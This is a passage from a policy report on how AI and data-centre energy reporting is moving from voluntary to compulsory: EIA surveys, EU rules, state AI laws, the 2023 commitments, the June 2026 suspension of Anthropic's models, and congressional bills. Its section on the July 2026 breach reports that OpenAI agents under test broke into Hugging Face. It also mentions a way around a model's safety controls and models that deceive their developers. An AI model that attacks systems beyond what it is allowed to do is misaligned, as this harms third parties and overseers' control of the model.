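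The companies could therefore refuse because of the paperwork rules, not because of any bargain with the industry. In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms volunteer because doing so may prevent a law. But a data-centre operator that answered EIA's questions was helping to write a compulsory form, and EIA had said so. An operator that opposed the mandate might have done better not to answer, although it would then have had no influence on the form's questions.

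Senator Warren's office (2026) presented the reply as the first announcement of a mandatory survey, made in response to the senators' request. The timing only partly supports this, because EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, had told Reuters the day before the senators wrote that the pilots would eventually lead to "a mainstay-type survey". The letter may have prompted EIA to say publicly that the survey would be compulsory, but EIA had already prepared the pilots.

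### What an agency learns from a pilot

A pilot builds the authority's capacity more than the firms'. Before an agency can require answers, it has to know which firms to ask, what records they keep and how they will interpret the questions.

Suppose a landlord owns a data centre that uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, including 60 GWh used by a tenant's servers. If an agency asks each company for "your data-centre electricity use", the landlord may report 100 GWh and the tenant 60 GWh, both answering honestly, for a total of 160 GWh. In a pilot, the agency can call them, find the overlap and rewrite the question. In a national survey of 1,400 sites, the same error would make the national total wrong and give companies a reason to dispute any penalty.

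An agency also learns from a pilot how long the form takes to fill in, which it has to estimate when it applies for clearance. EIA gave each pilot respondent only some of the questions, chosen to suit the location, so it could test many questions without giving anyone a long form.

A voluntary pilot can mislead an agency because the companies that answer may differ from those that don't. Suppose half the companies have good meters and need six hours to complete the form, while the other half need 14. If only the first half take part, the agency will expect an average of six hours when the true average is ten. The second half could then reasonably say that the compulsory form is more burdensome than promised. A compulsory pilot, such as the 2024 BIS survey, avoids some of this problem but needs stronger legal backing from the start.

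### Form EIA-872

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey of every American data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt. According to the official notice, as reported in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, EIA-872, or about 8.7 hours each. At the notice's rate of $94.94 an hour, this would cost about $1.16 million a year, or about $830 per respondent.

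In April, EIA defined a data centre for the pilots as a building, or a marked-off part of one, that mainly houses servers, together with their power, cooling and network systems. The proposed form uses a similar definition but also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). EIA may have added campuses because of what it learned from pilot respondents, but it is hard to be sure. No pilot results seem to have been published, and EIA signed the notice on 23 November, less than eight weeks after the date by which it had expected to finish the pilots.

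Voltgrid News says that the notice does not state whether answering will be mandatory. EIA wrote in April that it planned a compulsory survey and would use the notice-and-comment procedure it has now begun. But the new survey will be part of EIA's statistics on commercial energy use, and the main survey in that series has traditionally been voluntary for building owners, so this one may be too. EIA wants to run the survey in 2027. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and the budget office then has to approve the form, which should show whether answering is mandatory.

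EIA would publish only combined figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law allows the answers to be used only for statistical purposes and makes it a serious crime for an official to wrongly disclose them. It guards against function creep better than the ban on leaking trade secrets does, because it also restricts how the government uses the answers. A regulator couldn't use a site's answer to build a case against its owner.

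### Congress and the states

Congress has meanwhile passed a law on electricity figures from a different group of companies. Patel (2026) reports in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* that Congress approved an overhaul of energy permitting at the start of December. President Trump signed the law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 3 December, according to El Comercio's *Trump firmó una ley para proteger a los estadounidenses de aumentos* (2026).

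Published accounts of BAAJA's reporting provision are less detailed than those of its rules on who pays for new power lines. The September draft contained a section requiring new reports on data-centre load. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that this section covered sites whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. A factory with its own server room would not have counted. 商傳媒, citing the legal news service JD Supra, reports that the version Congress passed requires EIA to change an existing survey, Form 861, to include computing sites.

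Electricity suppliers already have to file Form 861 every year. If the law works as reported, they will have to give EIA more detail about the data centres they serve, while the data centres themselves may have nothing to file. This would expand an existing duty without making it more compulsory. EIA could also use the suppliers' data to check the answers on its new form, or to fill some of the gaps if that form turns out to be voluntary.

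A 2024 bill in Congress would have set up a voluntary system for reporting AI's environmental effects. A 2026 bill would require annual public reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts, with penalties for reports more than six months late, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Neither bill has become law, so there is no voluntary system to make compulsory. The change shows that some legislators now want compulsory reporting, and it may matter after January, when Democrats take control of the House.

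Pennsylvania has gone further than Congress. A July 2026 law requires data centres in Pennsylvania to report their annual energy use to the state (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*). It also requires the grid operator PJM to give state regulators more information about how it forecasts demand.

Texas has tried three kinds of request in one year, with very different results. About 7 per cent of firms answered a state survey. The governor's audit then made answering a condition of grid connection, and 95 per cent of projects responded, although it had more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, then asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates, and six had agreed by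 3 December.

The threat can't explain all of the rise from 7 to 95 per cent, because the surveys covered different groups. The third request is easier to interpret because it went to projects in the same audit. Most had already collected the figures, so publishing them would have taken almost no staff time. They seem to have objected to the publicity. ERCOT thought that many disliked revealing their exact location, and has offered to publish only the county.

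Developers also lose little by refusing in this case, because ERCOT will not name the projects that refuse. That makes it harder for the public to treat a refusal as bad news, as the unravelling argument requires. One of the state's utility commissioners used the threat of legislation instead, telling data centres that publishing would show them to be good neighbours before the legislature meets. The threat is real, since lawmakers have filed several bills to restrict data centres and the governor-elect has promised a moratorium. It had still persuaded few developers by early December.

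### European data centres

In 2008 the European Commission launched a voluntary code of conduct on data-centre energy efficiency. Participants promised to follow recommended practices and report their energy use every year, and several hundred data centres took part. In 2023 the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive and made reporting compulsory for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those used for defence and civil protection. The recommended practices remain voluntary, since the directive only requires governments to encourage data centres of one megawatt or more to take them into account.

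Data-centre operators report their energy and water use, re-use of waste heat and share of renewable energy to a European database, either directly or through their national government. The database publishes totals by country and for the whole EU, but figures for individual sites remain confidential.

The first reports were due in September 2024, but only a little over a third of the data centres required to report did so, according to a technical study for the Commission. The law was new, and some countries were late in writing it into national legislation. Each country also sets its own penalties, so operators could miss the deadline without consequence where no working penalty existed. Germany had by then passed its own stricter law, with a 300-kilowatt threshold and fines for operators that do not report.

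The Texas audit got a much higher share of answers than a European directive did in its first year, because the Texan projects were still waiting for power, while most European sites already had it. A legal duty (step 4) can produce less information than a requirement tied to a benefit (step 3) if the benefit is valuable and the legal penalty is weak or missing.

### From alerts to standards on the American grid

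Grid operators want data for a different reason from EIA's. They need to know where the largest electricity users are and how those users' equipment behaves when the voltage changes, so an annual total is of little use to them.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has several ways to address the industry. Its mildest alert only gives advice. A stronger kind recommends specific measures, and recipients are free to reject the measures but have to report what they did about them. NERC issued an alert of this second kind on large loads in September 2025. It reached the utilities and grid operators on NERC's register, but data centres generally weren't on the register, so NERC was asking about them through their suppliers.

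The next measure was PJM's register of large electricity users, which has a threshold of 50 megawatts, according to 商傳媒. NERC has also sent FERC reliability standards that would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts with a supply voltage of 100 kilovolts or more. The standards become law only when FERC approves them, after which violations can bring fines of more than a million dollars a day.

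This sequence resembles the re-use of measuring systems. NERC first learned from utilities what they knew about their large customers, PJM's register then required some utilities to identify those customers, and a standard can now refer to a class of sites that has already been counted. The alert was not the only reason for standards. Data centres kept disconnecting from the network during faults, including nearly 3.9 gigawatts of load in July 2026, and that would have been a reason for standards even without the alert.

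| Start | Electricity scheme | Who reports | Step in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | EIA survey of cryptocurrency miners | Miners | 0, after about a month at step 4 |
| September 2024 | EU energy reports | Data centres from 500 kilowatts | 4, or 5 where a country has penalised an operator |
| September 2025 | NERC alert | Utilities and grid operators | 4 for replying, 1 for following the advice |
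| March 2026 | EIA pilots | 196 companies | 1 |
| July 2026 | Pennsylvania law | Data centres in the state | 4 once the duty applies |
| October 2026 | PJM register | Utilities, about users from 50 megawatts | 4 |
| 2027, if approved | Form EIA-872 | About 1,400 data centres | No score yet |
| Not yet fixed | NERC standards for computing sites | Data centres or their suppliers | No score yet |

Before 2026, the United States had few binding rules on data-centre energy use. The Congressional Research Service found in January 2026 that no binding energy standards applied explicitly to private data centres.

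### What electricity figures reveal about training

The thresholds for electricity reporting are low compared with those for training compute. They can be converted into numbers of chips at 1.4 kilowatts per AI chip, which includes power for cooling and other equipment. The last column is based on the assumption that every chip runs at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Threshold | AI chips | Time to train a model with 10^25 FLOP |
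|---|---|---|
| 500 kilowatts (EU energy reports) | about 360 | more than two years |
| 1 megawatt (Form EIA-872) | about 700 | about 13 months |
| 50 megawatts (PJM register, proposed NERC standards) | about 36,000 | 8 days |
| 140 megawatts (equal to the revoked US cluster threshold) | 100,000 | 3 days |

The European and EIA thresholds count only the computing equipment, so a site just above them could hold somewhat more chips than the table shows. But a site that could train one of the largest models in a few months would be far too big to be exempt from these reporting duties. Electricity reports can therefore give a nearly complete list of places to look for such training, if operators answer.

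A data centre's total energy use can't show whether anyone has trained a model there. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and roughly 10 GWh of electricity, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much of both. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 876 GWh. The larger run would account for about 11 per cent of that, and the rest could go to chatbots, video or ordinary business software. American data centres used about 176,000 GWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), so one run of 10^26 FLOP would have added about 0.06 per cent to their consumption.

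In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that EIA collect compulsory reports that separate the electricity used to train models from the electricity used to run them. According to the paper, estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, partly because researchers lack data from the companies.

Many respondents would find it difficult to report the split. A company such as Meta that trains models in its own buildings knows what its chips are doing, but a landlord that rents space to several tenants sees only how much power each one draws and would have to ask them what it is used for. EIA's notice contains no itemised list of questions, according to Voltgrid News, so the comment period is the time to argue for including a question about the split.

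The EU already collects data on the energy used to train AI models and the energy used by data centres, but keeps them in different places. The AI Office can ask a developer how much energy a model took to train, and the energy database holds each data centre's yearly consumption. To compare the two figures, an official would need to know where the model was trained and have access to that site's confidential data, which the operator supplied for a different purpose.

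## Reporting of AI tests, releases and incidents

Compute and electricity figures can show that a developer has probably trained a large model, but not what the model can do, how carefully the developer tested it, or whether it has caused harm. Developers first promised to share some of this information, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest ones to do so.

### What developers promised in 2023

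On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of every significant new model. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to give outsiders a way to report flaws. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

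The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. They set no deadlines and named no authority to receive reports. From the start, the companies presented the commitments as something a law might replace, saying they would keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what each had disclosed in public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a company that guards its parameters well but tells nobody gets the same score as one that does nothing. The commitments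 didn't require companies to show how they were keeping them, so outsiders often couldn't tell the difference.

A second set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Companies agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves too dangerous. Most large developers did so, but reviewers gave the results low marks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B− for keeping the Seoul promises and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites a rating of companies' risk management in which the best company scored 34 per cent.

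### What the state laws require

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The table compares the three measures with what large developers were already doing.

| | Practice before the laws | California's SB 53 | How New York and Illinois differ |
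|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that chose to sign a pledge | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | New York uses the same test; Illinois also puts duties on outside auditors |
| Safety framework | Most published one and could change it at will | Publish it, follow it, review it every year, and explain changes within 30 days | Both have a similar duty |
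| Release report | Usual, but sometimes late or thin | Due by the day of release | New York's final version is close to California's |
| Internal use | Rarely disclosed | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state's emergency office, normally every three months | New York's final version is close to California's |
| Incidents | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | New York allows 72 hours instead of 15 days; Illinois follows California |
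| Outside audit | Some companies paid for outside tests | None, but companies must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | New York follows California; Illinois requires an audit every year |
| Penalties | None specific to the pledges | Up to $1 million per violation | New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations; in Illinois auditors can face penalties too |
| Start | 2023 and 2024 | January 2026 | New York: January 2027; Illinois audits: 2028 |

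The start dates come from Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November 2026.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework, which had been voluntary, but lets them decide what it contains. The state can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for writing a weak one. A developer can also weaken its framework without being fined if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and it did not forbid the change.

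The duty to follow a published framework soon led to a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. The company denied the accusation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December, so the law stays at step 4 on the scale of compulsion.

California's rules went furthest beyond existing practice on internal use and incidents. A developer can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, and the 2023 commitments did not require a report during that time. The incident deadline was also new, although California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe that the model helps cause, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe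 more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of a million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns 500 million, and 0.01 per cent for one that earns 10 billion. The European maximum of 3 per cent would cost the larger developer 300 million.

Outsiders can't easily tell which developers the laws cover. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list contained only three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These figures are estimates, though each developer knows its own total. Anthropic doesn't publish its compute and had none of the three models, but it has released a framework specifically to comply with California's law.

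### Why the milder bills passed

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic published in 2025 to influence legislators. It found that the state bills closest to what companies already did became law, while the strictest failed.

The main example of failure is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and operators of computing clusters to check their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which has neither requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's bill lost its audit requirement, its protection for whistleblowers and a ban on releasing models that carry too much risk.

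The laws may resemble companies' existing practice for either of two reasons. Existing practice may have made a law easy to comply with, so undecided legislators had little reason to oppose it. This fits the experiments by Dana and Nadler, in which a company's adoption of a practice could raise support for a law requiring it. Or companies may have used their influence to remove requirements they weren't already meeting. The changes to the New York and California bills came amid industry opposition, which favours the second explanation for at least some provisions.

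CSIS prefers the term "coevolution". The same few companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft most of the texts. For example, Rishi Bommasani helped lead work on the European code and co-wrote the report that preceded SB 53. Once California had settled on a text that companies could accept, New York and Massachusetts moved towards it.

The finding rests on only six bills, which are not independent tests because they borrowed from each other. Two of them, in Massachusetts and Michigan, were still pending when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. SB 1047 is a less clear failure than it looks, because both houses of California's legislature passed it before the governor vetoed it. Illinois adopted the yearly audits that California and New York had rejected. Existing practice seems to have been a strong guide to what could pass without strictly limiting it.

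The Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December the president ordered a task force to be set up to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. So far, these efforts have not overturned SB 53.

### The European code and the duties behind it

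In the EU, the law came before the detailed voluntary commitments. The AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act gives few details on how to do this, and the voluntary code of practice supplies them.

The code replaces "undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on the harm, according to CSIS. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a major cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

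In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the statute creates the obligation, while most of the precision comes from the voluntary text. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to report a serious incident without undue delay, but it must work out for itself how long that is and defend its answer to the AI Office. Signing gives a developer some certainty but commits it to a fixed timetable.

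The code also commits signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the European market, and to have outsiders evaluate the model. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified experts. Even with these exceptions, companies complained that the evaluation requirement went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

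The European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American ones. The customer in the earlier example who trains a model with 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have all four duties in Europe and none under SB 53. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone for breaching these duties, so the European rules also remain at step 4.

### An invitation and an order in the same month

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The US government already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. According to CSIS, the White House considered having the government review the most capable models before release, for the first time under the Trump administration. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying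 firm BGR Group, a draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs secret tests of models' hacking skills and decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

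Taking part is voluntary, and a clause in the order states that nothing in its section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The clause is narrower than a ban, because a later section expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much machinery for reviewing models it created.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter suspending access for all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own employees, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

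Officials call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter, because it informs a company that it needs an export licence for something that didn't need one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. It had never sent one this broad. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names the two legal provisions that the letter cited:

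- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use a product.

Both provisions fit awkwardly. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the second provision concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the export rules govern transfers of sensitive technology, and that the department stretched them to cover merely using a model. Rozenshtein (2026),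 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

The government seems to have been worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the department to relent. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

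### How voluntary the review is

The suspension showed developers that the government could stop a release without a new law, and a developer deciding whether to take part in the 30-day review now has to consider that. It doesn't show what happens to a company that refuses the review, because the order gave officials 60 days to design it and no review was in place to refuse on 12 June.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model earns 10 million dollars a day. An 18-day suspension would cost the developer 180 million. A review that delayed the release by the full 30 days would cost 300 million, so no developer would volunteer just to avoid a suspension, however likely. If most of the review ran alongside the developer's own tests and delayed the release by only six days, it would cost 60 million. The developer would then volunteer if it put the chance of a suspension above one in three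 and expected the review to remove that risk. The length of the review therefore matters as much as the threat of suspension, which may explain why the industry fought over 14, 30 or 90 days.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Pre-release testing is at step 2 for these five developers and at step 1 for all others. The June letter put one company's release of two models at step 4 for 18 days, the same step at which the 2024 compute survey had put its recipients.

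Some observers suspected that the letter had more to do with Anthropic than with AI, in which case other developers have less to fear. The Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government singled it out. The letter may also discourage developers from reporting safety problems to the government. Unlike a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA, a developer that reports a way around its own safety controls gets no protection from punishment, and after June it has reason to think that a report could take its product off the market.

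### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, separate checks of those controls by an internal team and an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the results.

National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also doesn't set standards for auditors, require companies to publish what the auditors find, or include a promise to report incidents to the government. Commentators came to expect a law because a sentence near the end suggests that it "may make sense" to make the steps legally binding later. This doesn't commit anyone, since "may" leaves the matter open and the signatories can't pass laws. The Western Journal's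 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text that follows, where the companies commit to the controls "regardless of whether this is required".

The companies added dates to the accord on 3 December, at a meeting with members of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that the president created in October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

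These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they create no legal duty, so the accord is still at step 2.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Despite its wording, this is an invitation, step 1 on the scale, because the federal proposals for compulsory incident reporting had still not become law in late November, according to Tam. It came from officials who work for the same government that sent the June letter. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about 120 days after it began, around February 2027.

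### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had several proposals to write parts of this voluntary system into law. Most would also give someone the authority to stop a dangerous model, which the June letter had done under a statute written for exports.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Other main terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Incident reports within 15 days | In a House committee since July |
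| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government | A duty of care for developers; would override state laws | Reported in September, not law |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Would override some state laws | Offered to lawmakers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Tests by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Revised version published by its Democratic author |
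| MONITOR Act | The same kind of regulator, by refusing approval | A licence for every advanced model before release | New in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside companies; tests before internal use as well as release | Discussion draft with support from both parties |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the last three bills and rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. The paper describes the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That description fits the June suspension better than it does the text of the June order.

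The proposals have changed most in how they treat state law. The September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. A federal law of that kind can reduce compulsion by replacing strict state duties with milder national ones. In November, Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, has not put his name to the new version. None of the last three bills in the table would override stronger state laws.

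All of these proposals are at step 0. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both houses, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But the president can veto what they pass, and for that reason Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

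### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July.

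OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly a day after discovering it, which would have met every deadline in the state laws. But it discovered the attack a week after the attack ended. Deadlines that start at discovery don't shorten that delay, and they may even give a company a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. Better internal monitoring would have helped more.

It is also doubtful that SB 53 required a report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and the agents were in a test that encouraged them to attack computer systems. The European code does list serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that is not yet on the market.

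Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which might not have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The sponsors had probably written most of the bill before they knew about the breach, so the breach may have affected the bill's timing more than its content.

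### Sequence and cause

The order of events in 2026 rules out much of the explanation that incidents frightened politicians into making reporting compulsory.

| Date | Event | Could the July breach have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| September and December 2025 | California and New York adopt their laws | No |
| By June 2026 | Illinois legislators approve SB 315 | No |
| 2 June | Executive order invites pre-release review | No |
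| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish the draft that became the FRONTIER Act | No |
| 12–30 June | Suspension of Anthropic's models | No |
| 11–21 July | Attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement | |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Its timing, perhaps |
| 29 September | White House accord | In part |
| October | Task force tells companies to report incidents | Probably |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a stricter FRONTIER Act | In part, but the election is a rival explanation |

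Every American law that requires AI developers to report incidents, whether already in force or due to take effect, therefore predates the breach. A pledge, a request from a task force and a set of bills followed the breach.

The accord's wording is some evidence that the breach mattered. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The 2023 commitments contain nothing like this promise, and it is hard to explain without the summer's events. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would also cover an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, although there could be other reasons for including them.

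The midterm elections of 3 November may also help explain the stricter bills of November and December. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Trahan moved from a federal ceiling to a federal minimum 16 days after the vote and four months after the breach. Voters may have been reacting partly to AI incidents, but they were also angry about data centres and passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. An incident in a year without an election might have had less effect.

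The June events were more closely tied to their triggers. Officials began to consider reviewing models within weeks of learning what Mythos could do, and suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a reported flaw. Nobody had shown that either model had caused serious harm. The government reacted to what a model might do, and it used an invitation and an existing power because both were quicker than legislation.

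If another incident happens before Congress acts, lawmakers may hear about it informally. In November more than two dozen House members of both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. They intend to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong and advise Congress, but companies will be free to refuse to talk to them. From 1 January 2027, New York will require companies to report the incidents its law covers within 72 hours.

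## Indicators of growing or receding compulsion

In 2026 the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need, grew from seven signatories to 327 organisations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). In July the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, by a year or more. Neither change created a new legal duty. Tracking whether compulsion is growing requires measures that distinguish the spread of voluntary promises from changes to the law.

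### Compute and electricity reporting

Six measures describe how much a reporting scheme demands and what happens to the figures.

| Indicator | Formula or count | Data source | Reading if compulsion is growing | Reading against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Reported capacity ÷ total capacity, in megawatts | Official survey totals; independent estimates of the total | Rises after a new or wider duty | Falls, or rises only because firms volunteer or build larger sites |
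| Detail and frequency | Required answers per form × forms per year | The form and its instructions | More required answers a year | The authority drops questions or asks less often |
| Access | Number of agencies that can see a named site's figures | Confidentiality rules and data-sharing agreements | More agencies | Fewer agencies, or totals only |
| Permitted uses | Number of purposes the law allows | The statute or official notice | Enforcement or allocation joins statistics | Lawmakers restrict the data to statistics |
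| Penalties applied | Penalties ÷ missing or false reports | Court records and agency announcements | Rises from zero | Many missing reports and no penalty |
| End date | Years until the power to collect lapses | Clearance notices and expiry clauses in laws | The authority renews the scheme, or lawmakers remove the date | The date passes without renewal |

Legal coverage is the share of data-centre capacity that a reporting law applies to, and actual coverage is the share for which reports arrive. Suppose a country's data centres have 10,000 megawatts of capacity. If the law applies to sites with 9,000 megawatts, but sites with only 3,600 megawatts report, legal coverage is 90 per cent and actual coverage is 36 per cent. If actual coverage later rises to 80 per cent while legal coverage stays the same, compliance has improved, perhaps because the authority has started to enforce the law.

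The formula uses capacity because a count of sites can mislead. If nine 2-megawatt sites report and one 100-megawatt site refuses, the reports cover 90 per cent of the sites but only 15 per cent of the capacity.

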